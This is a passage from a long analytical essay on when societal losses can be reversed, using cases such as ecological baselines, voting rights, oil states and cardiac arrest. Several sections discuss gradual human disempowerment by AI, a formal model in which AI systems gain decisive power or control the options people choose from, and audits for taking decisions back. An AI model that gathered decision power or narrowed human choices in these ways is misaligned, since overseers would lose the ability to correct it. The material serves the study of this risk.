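Khader's caution seems right, and it applies to whole communities too. In north-central Arizona, pine forests have become much denser over the past century because people suppressed fires. Soga and Gaston describe a survey in which residents living near the forests were less willing than others to support thinning and controlled burning. The researchers inferred that these residents were used to dense forest and found it hard to see a thinned one as healthy. But the residents may just like trees, or worry about fires close to their homes. Showing them what the forest used to look like and why it changed could help distinguish these explanations. If they then supported thinning, their baseline had probably shifted. If they still didn't, their preference would need another explanation, and it might be reasonable.

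### If nobody wants it back, is there still a loss?

There is a tempting argument that a loss ends when people stop minding it:

1. Something is a loss to a society only if it makes somebody worse off.
2. Being without a thing makes people worse off only if they want it.
3. Nobody now wants the thing back.
4. So there is no longer a loss.

Elliot would reject premise 1 because he thinks wilderness has value of its own. But the premise is reasonable enough for institutions and skills, which exist to serve people.

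Premise 2 is much weaker. The German children who lost schooling to the bombing earned less as adults, whether or not they regretted losing it. Not complaining did not make the widows in Sen's example any healthier. Many losses harm people through things they still care about, such as their health or income, even if they never connect the harm to the loss.

Premise 3 is ambiguous, because people may not want something back either because they have never thought about it or because they have considered it and said no. People with a shifted baseline are in the first group. Somebody who doesn't know that their water contains lead has no wish to replace the pipes, but it would be odd to conclude that the lead does them no harm.

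Even if all the premises were true, the argument would show only that the loss had ended, not that it had never happened to the people who missed what was lost.

Some things that nobody misses are no loss. Telegraph operators could send Morse code very quickly, and hardly anyone is worse off because most people today can't. If we entirely ignored what people want, every obsolete skill and forgotten custom would count as a loss, and societies would have far too much to restore.

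A sensible middle position is that something people don't miss is still a loss if its absence harms them in ways they already care about, or if they would want it back once they understood what it was like. Applying the second condition requires a way to find out what they would want.

When fewer people miss what was lost, recovery becomes less likely because fewer will work for it, but this also weakens the case that the change is a loss. A forecaster should therefore judge whether the change can be reversed separately from whether it is a loss. Otherwise, a loss would stop counting as one once people forgot about it.

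### A generation that has always had AI

Imagine people born in 2025 who have used AI to write and make decisions since childhood. In a 2055 survey, nearly all of them say they would not like to be able to do these things unaided. There are at least three ways to test whether their answer is conclusive.

One approach is to ask what they would want if they were fully informed. Several philosophers, including Peter Railton, have explained what is good for a person roughly this way. This approach handles simple ignorance well, like that of the teenager by the river. But David Sobel objects that some knowledge comes only from living a certain way, and nobody can live every way at once. These people couldn't learn from a description what it is like to be good at unaided writing, because that takes years of practice.

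They would also probably get their information from an AI system. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people classified medical images with help from a biased AI system. They kept making more errors than other people after the researchers took the system away. Buijsman and colleagues suggest that a change in someone's values can be authentic only if the person could, at least in principle, become aware of it. This is a useful minimum, because people can't decide whether they endorse a change they can't notice. People who have used the same kind of system all their lives would find this condition hard to meet.

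The second test relies on people who have known both states. John Stuart Mill proposed in 1861 that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by all or almost all people who have experienced both. Someone who turned 18 in 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, would be 51 in 2055 and could compare writing with and without AI. But such people will be scarce by the 2080s, and nostalgia for their youth may bias their judgment. Thirty years of relying on AI may also distort the comparison by making unaided writing slow and painful for them.

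A society could create better judges by choosing people at random, paying them well enough that most agree to take part, and having them write without AI for two years. If most carried on after the payments stopped, that would be strong evidence that the survey had missed a real loss. If they went back to AI with relief, that would be evidence that there was little to miss, though two years might be too short for them to become good at writing without it.

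*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a third approach, meant to detect status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are just because they are that way. People who think it would be bad to increase something should either think it would be good to reduce it or explain why the present amount happens to be the best one. LessWrong's *Reversal test* illustrates this with lifespan. People who oppose longer lives should either favour shorter ones or have a strong reason to think the current length is ideal. Bostrom and Ord accept that people often can give such a reason.

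The test works less well in 2055 if people already do no unaided writing. They can't do less of it, so nobody can ask whether less would be better. It is also much less suspicious to claim that the best amount is zero than that it is somewhere in the middle, since zero is plainly the right amount of many things. The test would work better today, when most people do some writing alone and could do either more or less.

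Bostrom and Ord also have a "double" version of their test, which helps a little here. In their example, a chemical in the water is about to make everyone less intelligent, so people use gene therapy to raise their intelligence by the same amount. Later the chemical disappears, leaving everyone more intelligent than they were at the start. If they wouldn't then want to reverse the therapy, any earlier objection to becoming more intelligent was probably status quo bias. Similarly, we could imagine that a long failure of AI systems forced the people of 2055 to learn to write unaided. If they wouldn't choose to lose the ability again once the systems came back, what puts them off now is probably the effort of learning. That effort is a good reason to doubt that they will restore the skill, but they may still have lost something by being without it.

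The reversal test is just as awkward for older people who mourn the loss of unaided writing. If they think people did the right amount of it in 2020, they should explain why doing more, for instance by giving up spelling checkers, would have been wrong. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlooked one way to meet its burden of proof. The test is probably best used as a check on people who feel sure of their answer.

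Of the three, people who have known both states give the best evidence, because somebody can ask them. Full information is a good ideal, but nobody can run the test. How much people have lost may also depend on the task. Someone who has never written a complaint to a landlord without AI has probably lost very little, but someone who has never made a big decision alone may be unable to tell when advice doesn't suit them. That could harm them by their own standards, whatever they told the survey.

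### What records, museums and practice can preserve

Records can reverse a shifted baseline and revive a demand that had died out. Southern Australia lost its oyster reefs so thoroughly that people no longer knew how extensive they had been. Researchers reconstructed the loss from historical evidence, which helped persuade governments and private funders to pay for restoration. Alleway and colleagues report more than 40 restoration projects across five states by 2023.

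But the people who write records have shifting baselines too. Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia*, compared Chinese accounts of droughts and floods from 1470 to 1900 with evidence from tree rings. In October 1746, for example, someone wrote that the Tao River had risen more than in previous years, but a modern reader can learn little from this without knowing what those years were like. The written accounts matched the tree rings better when Song and colleagues judged each year against a window of 20 to 40 years instead of the whole period. The match was weak to begin with and improved only modestly, but the improvement suggests that "severe" often meant severe by the standards of one generation.

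Whoever chooses the baseline can also abuse it. Alleway and colleagues point out that colonists described land as untouched wilderness and used this to justify taking it from the Indigenous people who had looked after it.

People can learn from museums and lessons that something existed, but Soga and Gaston warn in a later review that information often has a limited and short-lived effect. Direct experience seems to work better. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), knowledge and personal experience of nature helped younger people overcome the age gap in the study of British birds. A small working example can provide such experience without a full restoration. Zealandia, a 225-hectare sanctuary in Wellington, New Zealand, aims to return its land as nearly as possible to its state before people arrived, and anyone in the city can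 visit.

Continued practice does something similar for a skill. A school that teaches some pupils to write without AI prevents deskilling among them and maintains a supply of people who know what writing is like both with and without it. But it can't preserve demand for the skill among everyone else. People who keep up an old craft by choice are unusually fond of it, so their enthusiasm doesn't show that others are missing out. A few practitioners also can't bring back the setting that gave the skill its meaning. For example, someone can still write a letter unaided, but the reader may no longer assume that the writer spent an evening on it.

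The safest record is a measurement against a fixed standard, because it doesn't depend on anyone's idea of normal. Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* reports a warning from the Yorkshire study's researchers that time can warp memories and that nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring. For writing, a country could give a random sample of adults the same unaided test every five years and keep the scripts. The tests would have to start soon. Most of Europe's biodiversity monitoring schemes began only in the late twentieth century, when human pressure on nature had already passed half of its present level, so even their earliest figures describe a damaged environment.

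## Who is left to press for restoration

People can miss something for decades without getting it back. The 34 House Democrats who asked for the Office of Technology Assessment's money in 2025 knew what they wanted, but the House has 435 members. The fourth criterion asks whether a loss still has restorers, and it has three parts:

- Somebody wants the thing back.
- The people who want it can organise, which takes money, contact with each other and the freedom to campaign.
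- They have leverage over whoever controls the decision. They might be able to vote a government out, win a lawsuit or withhold something it needs, such as work or taxes.

A campaign for restoration will usually fail, however cheap the restoration would be, unless the people affected want it, can organise, and have leverage over those who could grant it. Airline passengers would like more legroom, and airlines depend on their money, but millions of strangers can't easily agree to stop flying. The Tanzanian smallholders presumably want their land back and live close enough to organise, but they have little leverage over investors with a 99-year lease.

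### How restorers disappear

Some of the people who would press for restoration die or leave. The scientists whom Germany dismissed in 1933 knew well what their old departments had lost, but most of them had new careers abroad. A campaign can also shrink slowly. If it has 1,000 members and loses 5% of them a year, half are gone in about 14 years. If 20 new people also join each year, membership levels off at about 400. A forecaster should therefore look at how many people are joining a campaign as well as its present size.

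A loss can also take away the power people need to reverse it. In 1898 Louisiana adopted a constitution with literacy and property tests for voting, and exempted men whose fathers or grandfathers had been able to vote in 1867. The number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,000 in 1900, and those who had lost the vote could no longer use elections to regain it.

Congress passed the Voting Rights Act 67 years later. Black southerners campaigned for it at great personal risk, but they had allies whom Louisiana couldn't disenfranchise, including northern voters and the millions of Black Americans who had moved to states where they could vote. So even when a loss has stripped its victims of power, people elsewhere may still be able to press for restoration.

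Finally, many people may stand to gain from a restoration, but each by too little to act. Suppose restoring a public service would be worth $5 a year to each of 10 million people and would cost each of 50 companies $600,000 a year. The public would gain $50 million a year and the companies would lose $30 million. Hardly anyone will spend an evening campaigning for $5, especially since they will get it anyway if others do the work, but each company has good reason to hire a lobbyist. People may also hold back because they don't expect anyone else to join in, as could have happened with the shopkeepers of Hiroshima.

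### Why a majority can reject what it would later support

A restoration can lack supporters because people don't know whether they would benefit from it. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) showed that this uncertainty can defeat a reform even if voters are rational, don't mind risk and know exactly how many people will gain.

Suppose 100 people vote on reopening a railway. (The numbers come from Fernandez and Rodrik's work on free trade.) If it reopens, 60 people will each gain 0.2 units and 40 will each lose 0.2, so the vote would pass by 60 to 40 if everyone knew how they would fare. But only 40 of the winners know that they will win, perhaps because they live near the old stations. The other 60 voters know that 20 of them will gain and 40 will lose, but not which group they are in. Each has a one in three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two in three chance of losing 0.2,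 for an expected loss of about 0.067. All 60 therefore vote no, and the railway stays closed.

Uncertainty can also produce the opposite mistake. In another of their examples, 10% of voters know they will gain 0.3. The other 90% don't know whether they will be among the 20% of all voters who also gain 0.3 or the 70% who lose 0.067. Each of these uncertain voters expects to gain about 0.015, so everybody votes yes, and 70% of all voters regret it.

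Voters are more likely to correct the mistake of passing a reform that hurts most of them than the mistake of rejecting one that would help most of them, so the two mistakes don't cancel out over many votes. Once a reform passes, people learn how they fare under it, and a disappointed majority can repeal it. If it fails, they learn nothing new and vote no next time for the same reason. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that this favours whatever arrangement already exists, which after a loss is the one without what was lost.

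They thought this could explain why business later became the strongest defender of trade reform in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments had opened the economies against its wishes. The cases fit the theory, though business owners might also have changed their minds for other reasons, such as a boom in world trade.

In the railway example, the winners gain 12 units in total and the losers lose 8, so the winners could compensate every loser in full and keep 4. But after the vote the winners are a majority and can refuse to pay, so voters who foresee this have no reason to trust a promise of compensation.

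A trial period might work better, because it gives people the information that a rejected reform never produces. But people who expect the railway to close again in two years won't move house or change jobs to take advantage of it, so the trial will make the railway look less useful than a permanent one would be. Trials therefore work best for things whose benefits appear quickly.

In a comment also titled *Resistance to Reform* (2004), the economist Antonio Ciccone argued that reforms may last better than Fernandez and Rodrik's model implies. A reform encourages people to move into the activities that benefit from it, and they then vote to keep it, even if they would have voted against it with full knowledge beforehand. This can help a restoration last once it has happened, but it can also make one harder to achieve, because the change that caused the loss may have won supporters in the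 same way.

The theory applies least to recent losses, since people who used the railway last year have a fair idea of whether they want it back. They become less sure as they move and change jobs, and younger people never used it. A loss can therefore become harder to reverse politically even if the cost of reversing it stays the same.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

AI might eventually weaken the leverage of almost everybody at once. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without any AI system seizing power, through a long series of ordinary decisions to use AI instead of people. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

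1. Economies, states and cultures serve people's interests fairly well at present.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without people.
3. AI will increasingly do the work and thinking that these systems now need from people, which weakens both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards things that people don't want, AI will pursue those things more effectively.
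5. Losing influence in one system makes it harder to keep in the others, because economic power affects politics and culture, and culture affects how people vote and spend.
6. People could therefore lose their influence over all of these systems, and the loss could be effectively irreversible.

The first premise requires only that institutions now serve people to some degree and could serve them much worse, so it can hold even in an unjust society.

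The second premise matters most for whether anybody could restore what was lost. A government needs people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and mostly obey the law, so it has practical reasons to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Suppose 80 of every 100 units of a government's revenue come from taxing people's work. A general strike lasting a quarter of the year costs it 20 units. If AI companies later pay nearly all the tax and people's work brings in only 5 units, the same strike costs 1.25 units, and the government can ignore the strikers even if they are as angry and well organised as before.

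Citizens might keep the right to vote. But when a government refuses to accept an election result, it is usually officials, soldiers or workers who force it out, by refusing to cooperate, follow orders or work. If AI systems replace them and obey the government, citizens lose the means to enforce their votes. They may also stop wanting their influence back, since AI would produce much of the culture that shapes what they want.

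*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and will never again have a realistic means of restoring it. Numerous, prosperous people could still meet this definition. Using AI to make decisions isn't enough to meet it because, as the paper points out, people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules or take back authority.

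### What oil-rich states suggest

No country yet runs mainly on AI, but some governments already get most of their money from something other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call these rentier states, and the usual example is a government funded by oil. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, compares a future government funded by AI taxes with rentier states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It argues that governments should pass such a tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The paper exaggerates when it claims that most people in these countries live in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. But their citizens do have little say in government, which is the part of the comparison that matters here.

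Citizens may regain some influence when the oil money declines. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) tracks 36 countries whose oil production peaked and then fell for at least ten years, using an index that scores elections, voting rights and freedom of expression from 0 to 1. Before the peak, these countries' scores showed no trend relative to the rest of the sample. Fifteen years after it, their scores had risen by about 9 percentage points relative to the sample's trend, or about 13 points in countries where production peaked after 1980.

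The timing fits the idea that governments with less oil money need their citizens more. In the 27 countries with revenue data, government revenue had fallen by about 10% of GDP ten years after the peak. Protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive, while violent repression didn't increase. Something else that coincided with the peaks might explain these changes, though Andersen and colleagues think that is unlikely. Even after the peaks, the oil producers were much less democratic than countries without oil.

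Scholars disagree about how much harm oil does to democracy. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that the harm occurs overwhelmingly in the major oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may have helped new democracies survive in some other places. Mexico and Indonesia became democratic while producing a lot of oil. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, find that oil hasn't transformed politics in Guyana the way the resource curse theory predicts, although its democracy is under threat for other reasons.

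So citizens don't always lose their influence when a government doesn't depend on their work, and institutions that were strong beforehand probably protect them. But oil states test only part of the argument about AI, because a government with oil still needs people to run its offices and fight its wars. The encouraging result about recovery may not apply to AI either. Oil fields run down whether or not a ruler wants them to, which eventually makes citizens useful again, but there is no similar reason to expect AI to run out.

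### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

The researcher Tom Davidson thinks the argument shows a risk that power will become concentrated in a few people, rather than that everyone will lose it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes, he points out that wages aren't the only source of income. If AI does all the work but owns nothing, the income goes to the people who own the AI. Governments could also tax AI heavily and give the money to everyone else.

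Davidson also finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments would lose control. If AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what they intend, it could warn them that they were about to lose power and help them cooperate to prevent it. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

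One reply is that owning something on paper may not give a person control over it. Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but the King has very little say in how it is spent. Income from property also depends on a government that protects property. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but in an economy without jobs they would have nothing to fall back on. The comparison with kings has limits, since British monarchs didn't lose their power quietly. One was beheaded and another deposed, which suggests that powerful people notice when they are losing power and fight to keep it.

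Davidson's objection seems strong against the claim that everyone will lose influence, but it gives much less reason to think that the people who did lose it could get it back. As Pols and Romijn argued, a change can be irreversible for one group and not for another. If a thousand people kept control of AI and eight billion lost their leverage, the thousand could reverse this whenever they liked, but they would have the least reason to. Restoration would then depend mainly on whether anyone outside that group could press them, just as the disenfranchised voters of Louisiana depended on people elsewhere.

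Davidson also questions whether handing over decisions is bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and aligned AI might make decisions that served them better. He could be right, but this is a reason to doubt that the change would be a loss, not a reason to doubt that it would be permanent. If people kept a realistic way to take the decisions back, they could find out whether he was right with less risk.

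### Could people stop it in time?

Disempowerment of this kind would happen slowly, so people might notice and respond. Davidson argues that they would understand the problem much better once it had begun, and that they would all have an enormous incentive to solve it if they were all losing power. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, so they could ban it from critical sectors or license only the systems with a good record.

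Voters could use these powers today. But people would probably want their influence back most strongly after they had lost most of it, when they would be less able to regain it. Suppose, for illustration, that the public's leverage falls steadily from 100 to 0 over fifty years, and that forcing through a major reform requires leverage of at least 40. The public can then force one through until year 30. If most people become alarmed in year 20, they have ten years to act, but if they become alarmed in year 35, they are five years too late. A gradual loss gives people more warning than a coup, but they have to act while they still have enough leverage.

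Fernandez and Rodrik's argument suggests why people might not press for restoration. Each decision to use AI has obvious benefits for whoever makes it, while the loss of influence is spread across everybody. A law that reversed many of these decisions would help some people and hurt others, and few could be sure which group they would be in.

The economist Tyler Cowen is more sceptical. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he asks when humans were ever in control. He points out that any one person has almost no bargaining power against the rest of society, yet society hardly ever gangs up on a law-abiding individual, because people don't collude enough. He sees no reason to think AI systems would collude either, especially across rival countries, and expects many people to own AI and keep each other in check.

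The argument rests only on the claim that governments and companies now have reasons to care what people want, so it is compatible with Cowen's correct point that humanity has never steered history as a group. AI systems wouldn't have to collude either, since competition could push each company separately to replace its workers. The point about lone individuals is harder to assess. One person is safe partly because other people care what happens to them, and partly because courts and voters have enough leverage to enforce the law. If nearly everyone lost leverage together, that protection could weaken even if nobody conspired. Wide ownership of AI would help a great deal, so it is worth checking whether ownership is spreading.

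### A formal model of losing control

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, have tried to make this kind of loss measurable in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They start from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members get their way whenever they all agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive.

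They propose three measures: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who is in them. They also describe three ways in which AI can reduce human control:

- **Human disenfranchisement:** fewer people take part in the decision.
- **AI enfranchisement:** AI systems gain decision-making power of their own.
- **Agenda control:** AI systems influence which options people get to choose from.

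A committee of five that decides by majority vote, for example, has ten minimal winning coalitions, because any three members can win and there are ten ways to choose three from five. Suppose AI systems replace the members one at a time.

| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
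| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Replacing the first person with an AI member removes six of the ten all-human coalitions, although people still hold 80% of the seats. With two AI members, people can win without AI support only if all three agree. With three, people always need AI support to win, while the AI members can win on their own. Because no single replacement looks dramatic, Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking these coalitions over time.

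How AI joins the committee also matters. If two of the five people leave and nobody replaces them, the remaining three can form three minimal coalitions of two, all of them human. If two AI systems instead join the original five people, a majority becomes four out of seven, and only five of the 35 minimal coalitions are all human, even though no person has lost a seat.

A count of seats doesn't show agenda control. Suppose five people choose among three proposals that an AI system has selected from a list of twenty. All ten minimal coalitions are human, but the committee can't choose any of the other seventeen proposals, even if it would have preferred one. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes this as the subtlest of the three mechanisms because people wouldn't know what the system had left out.

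The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how close a society is to this point, which they treat as the point of irreversibility. But the number of coalitions can be misleading unless we also know who belongs to them. A committee of five people that requires unanimity has only one minimal coalition, all five members, and AI has no power over it. A committee of five AI systems that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, and people have no vote in it.

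The arithmetic also doesn't show that people would get worse decisions. A mixed coalition may do exactly what its human members want, and AI members needn't vote together. The model can describe how decision-making power is distributed, but it doesn't estimate how likely people are to lose it.

A count of coalitions can't establish that a loss is irreversible. Suppose a city council appoints five AI systems to its planning committee. People have no votes on the committee, but the council can dismiss all five systems at its next meeting. If the AI systems also controlled who sat on the council, the count of the committee's coalitions would be the same, but nobody could dismiss them. So one also has to ask who can change the rules, and who can remove anyone who can change them.

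Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover from the end state: the AI systems would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. These reasons closely match the criteria of motivated actors, knowledge and cost, so they are things to check in each case rather than consequences of the mathematics.

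### Testing whether people could take decisions back

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. To do so, they would need to keep enough human expertise, knowledge of how the institution works and ways for people to deliberate together. Moon and Boudreaux also suggest minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. In the five-member committee, requiring three human members would preserve one possible all-human majority of three, and requiring four would preserve four such majorities.

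RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override the AI, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. A low override rate could mean either that the AI is nearly always right or that staff have stopped checking. An organisation could tell the difference by slipping in 50 recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many the staff catch.

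A more direct test would be a drill. Suppose an office uses AI to decide 1,000 benefit claims a day. For one week, staff, instead of the AI, decide a random sample of 100 claims a day. Experienced outside assessors then check the results. If staff can handle only 30 a day, the office can estimate how many more people it would need. If they get through all 100 but make many more mistakes than the office used to, the office needs to retrain them. Repeating the drill every year would show whether the ability was fading while there was still time to act.

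A drill like this tests knowledge and cost, but the office could pass it and still never take the decisions back. Someone with authority has to want to take them back, and has to be able to withstand pressure from those who benefit from the current arrangement, such as the company that supplies the AI or a finance ministry that likes the savings. Auditors should therefore identify who could order the change, whether they would need the consent of the supplier or the AI, and what they would lose by giving the order. If a minister could switch the system off but would have to explain to voters why their claims now took three weeks, the minister may be unable to use that power in practice.

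## Combining the criteria into one judgement

If a minister has the money, staff and time to take decisions back from an AI system but never dares to, the decisions stay with the machine. One missing condition is enough to prevent recovery, which suggests a simple way to combine the four criteria:

1. A society can recover a loss only if it can afford the cost, has enough time, still has the knowledge and has people who will work for it.
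2. At least one of these conditions fails.
3. So the society won't recover the loss.

If this is right, a forecaster who finds that one condition is clearly missing can stop looking. The argument is valid, but premise 1 is too strong, because people can sometimes regain a missing condition or manage without it.

### Is each condition necessary?

Lost knowledge can often be recovered with enough money, as it was when the United States remade Fogbank. That effort might have failed if nothing had been left to study, as happens when the last speaker of an unrecorded language dies. When something is left to study, missing knowledge mostly makes restoration slower and more expensive. A forecaster who has already included relearning in the cost shouldn't also count the missing knowledge as a separate failure.

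More effort can shorten the time a task takes, up to a point, as it did in the Manhattan Project. But no budget could make the ozone layer recover by next year, or give a forty-year-old the schooling she missed as a child.

An affordable cost is harder to do without, because somebody has to pay for the restoration. But a restoration that looks unaffordable may become affordable within the forecast period if the price falls or a richer ally joins the restorers.

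New restorers can appear long after the old ones have gone. Ben-Yehuda was born about 1,700 years after Hebrew lost its native speakers. Occasionally something comes back when nobody is trying to restore it. People had considered the New Zealand storm petrel extinct for 160 years when birdwatchers spotted one in 2003. According to Discover Magazine's *How do we know when a species is extinct*, the government had already begun clearing cats and rats from the region to protect native wildlife, which inadvertently let the petrel nest again. Japan's bombed cities recovered in a similar way, because many families were trying to rebuild their own homes rather than a city.

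Institutions rarely come back unless someone deliberately revives them. The Office of Technology Assessment, for example, won't return unless Congress decides to fund it. For losses like this, motivated actors come closest to being a strictly necessary condition, because they can raise money and relearn skills, but money and skills achieve nothing if nobody uses them.

Even all four conditions together don't guarantee success. *Cognitive biases can play a role in extinction assessments* (Can and D'Cruze, 2023) describes how the zoologist Özgün Emre Can planned a workshop and field survey in eastern Turkey after reports in the early 2000s of a large striped cat that might have been a Caspian tiger. He had expertise and the support of a US government fund, but security problems stopped the work.

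### The chance of recovery as a product

It is better to ask how likely each condition is than whether it holds. Suppose a navy has closed its school for navigating by the stars, and a forecaster wants to know whether it will teach the skill again within 15 years. The forecaster estimates:

- a 90% chance that the navy can afford it;
- if so, an 80% chance that enough knowledge survives to teach it;
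- if both hold, a 70% chance that senior officers push for it;
- if all three hold, a 50% chance that they keep pushing until the school is working.

With C for cost, K for knowledge, A for actors, T for time and a vertical bar for "given that", the formula is:

P(recovery) = P(C) × P(K | C) × P(A | C, K) × P(T | C, K, A)

The chance of recovery is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.25. Recovery is unlikely, even though each condition is at least as likely to hold as to fail. The true chance is a little lower if something else, such as a war, could stop the work, and a little higher if the skill might return without one of the conditions.

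A 75% chance that the navy never gets the skill back is high, but most people wouldn't call it "very probable". The loss doesn't count as recoverable either. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) has a label for similar cases in its Red List, which ranks species by their risk of extinction. It tags some critically endangered species as "possibly extinct", which means people should still look for them, according to Search for Lost Birds' *What happens when a lost bird is lost forever?*. "Possibly irreversible" would be a useful label for losses like the navy's.

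When a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of the conditions for recovery, each estimate after the first has to assume that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose the forecaster instead asks four experts about one condition each, and every expert says 70%. Multiplying their answers gives 24%. Suppose also that all four conditions depend on whether the navy's budget grows, which has a 60% chance of happening. If it grows, each condition independently has a 90% chance of holding, and if it doesn't, each has a 40% chance. The experts' estimates are correct, because 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7, but the chance that all four conditions hold is 0.6 × 0.9⁴ + 0.4 × 0.4⁴, or about 40%. Multiplying the estimates makes recovery look much less likely than it is, because the conditions tend to fail together when the budget doesn't grow.

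When the survival of any one of several things would prevent a loss, wrongly treating their fates as independent can make the loss seem less likely than it is. The IUCN's *Red List Guidelines* (2025) warn that assessors who treat a species' populations as independent may underestimate its risk of extinction, presumably because one drought or disease can kill them all. Similarly, if three schools taught navigation by the stars and each had a 70% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survived would be 97% if their fates were independent, but only 70% if a single budget decision would close all three or none.

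### How one failure leads to another

The conditions also affect each other over time. Suppose reopening the navy's school would cost 10 units in the first year, when twenty former instructors could still teach, and the navy is willing to pay 15 but nobody is in a hurry. After ten years most of the instructors have retired, and the navy would have to send officers abroad to learn, which raises the cost to 18. Officers who wanted the school stop asking for it because they expect a refusal. Their successors have never used a sextant and don't see anything missing. By the time the last instructor dies, the navy has lost the skill, the people who could explain its use, and the people who wanted it back, even though it never decided to give the skill up permanently.

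This resembles the growing cost of the county's railway, except that here rising costs also drive away the people doing the restoring. The process can also go the other way, when a few visible successes attract people who had thought the cause was hopeless, as may have happened in the centre of Hiroshima. *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* points out that how science and society respond to a decline can strongly influence, for better or worse, whether a species dies out.

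Working on the weakest condition would usually be best if the conditions didn't affect each other. In the navy's case, raising the last factor from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the chance of recovery to about 30%, whereas raising the first from 0.9 to 1 lifts it only to 28%. But paying two instructors to keep teaching would preserve knowledge, hold down the cost and keep some people who cared about the skill. An action that improves three conditions at once may well be worth more than fixing the weakest.

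### Two ways to be wrong

Conservationists call giving up too early the "Romeo error." Romeo kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead, and when she wakes, she kills herself too. Similarly, people may stop protecting a species they think is extinct, and it then dies out. The Scientific American article *Why Don't We Hear about More Species Going Extinct?* describes the Cebu flowerpecker, a Philippine bird that experts declared extinct early in the twentieth century. The bird turned up again in 1992 in a tiny fragment of forest. It survives, but there could have been many more if people had kept trying to protect it.

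International experts considered the Caspian tiger extinct after a survey in the 1950s found none in Iran, but a hunter killed one in eastern Turkey in 1970. Can and D'Cruze think that a few may have lived until the early 1990s, and that the lack of surveys wasted a chance to save them. The later evidence is mostly sightings and local testimony, so the extinction date is uncertain. A survey might not have been enough to save the tigers, since hunters in the region were reportedly killing up to eight a year. But as long as experts believed there were no tigers, nobody had a reason to stop the hunting.

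It is hard to learn how common this error is, because people who give up never see what would have happened if they had continued. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to find out for patients at one American hospital who were unresponsive after doctors restarted their hearts. In 1,431 cases the patient had died and it was unclear whether further treatment would have helped, mostly because doctors had withdrawn life support. Three or four experts reviewed each case and estimated the chance that, with further treatment, the patient would have woken up and left hospital alive.

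| Experts' estimates | Cases |
|---|---|
| All put the chance below 1% | 518 (36.2%) |
| They disagreed about whether it was at least 1% | 686 (47.9%) |
| All put it at 1% or more | 227 (15.9%) |

The experts unanimously regarded only about a third of these patients as nearly hopeless, but this doesn't mean that most of the others would have recovered. In 86% of all cases, every expert put the chance of recovery below 10%, and nobody can check those estimates now. When a patient dies after doctors withdraw treatment, the death can look like confirmation that the patient couldn't have recovered, which makes the next team of doctors more pessimistic. People who study failed restorations face the same problem if nobody seriously tried in most of those cases.

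Treating an irreversible loss as recoverable is also expensive, because people pay for a restoration that never finishes and neglect prevention. Suppose a loss would do 100 units of lasting harm if nobody reversed it, and preventing it would cost 30 units. A planner who thinks there is an 80% chance of recovery expects only 20 units of lasting harm, so does nothing. If the true chance is 25%, the expected harm is 75 units and the planner should have paid for prevention.

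Before a loss, overestimating the chance of reversing it does more damage, because people fail to prevent the loss. Afterwards, underestimating that chance may do more damage, because people stop trying to reverse it. Forecasters should still give everyone the same honest estimate, rather than lowering it before a loss and raising it afterwards, and let decision-makers weigh the harm from each error.

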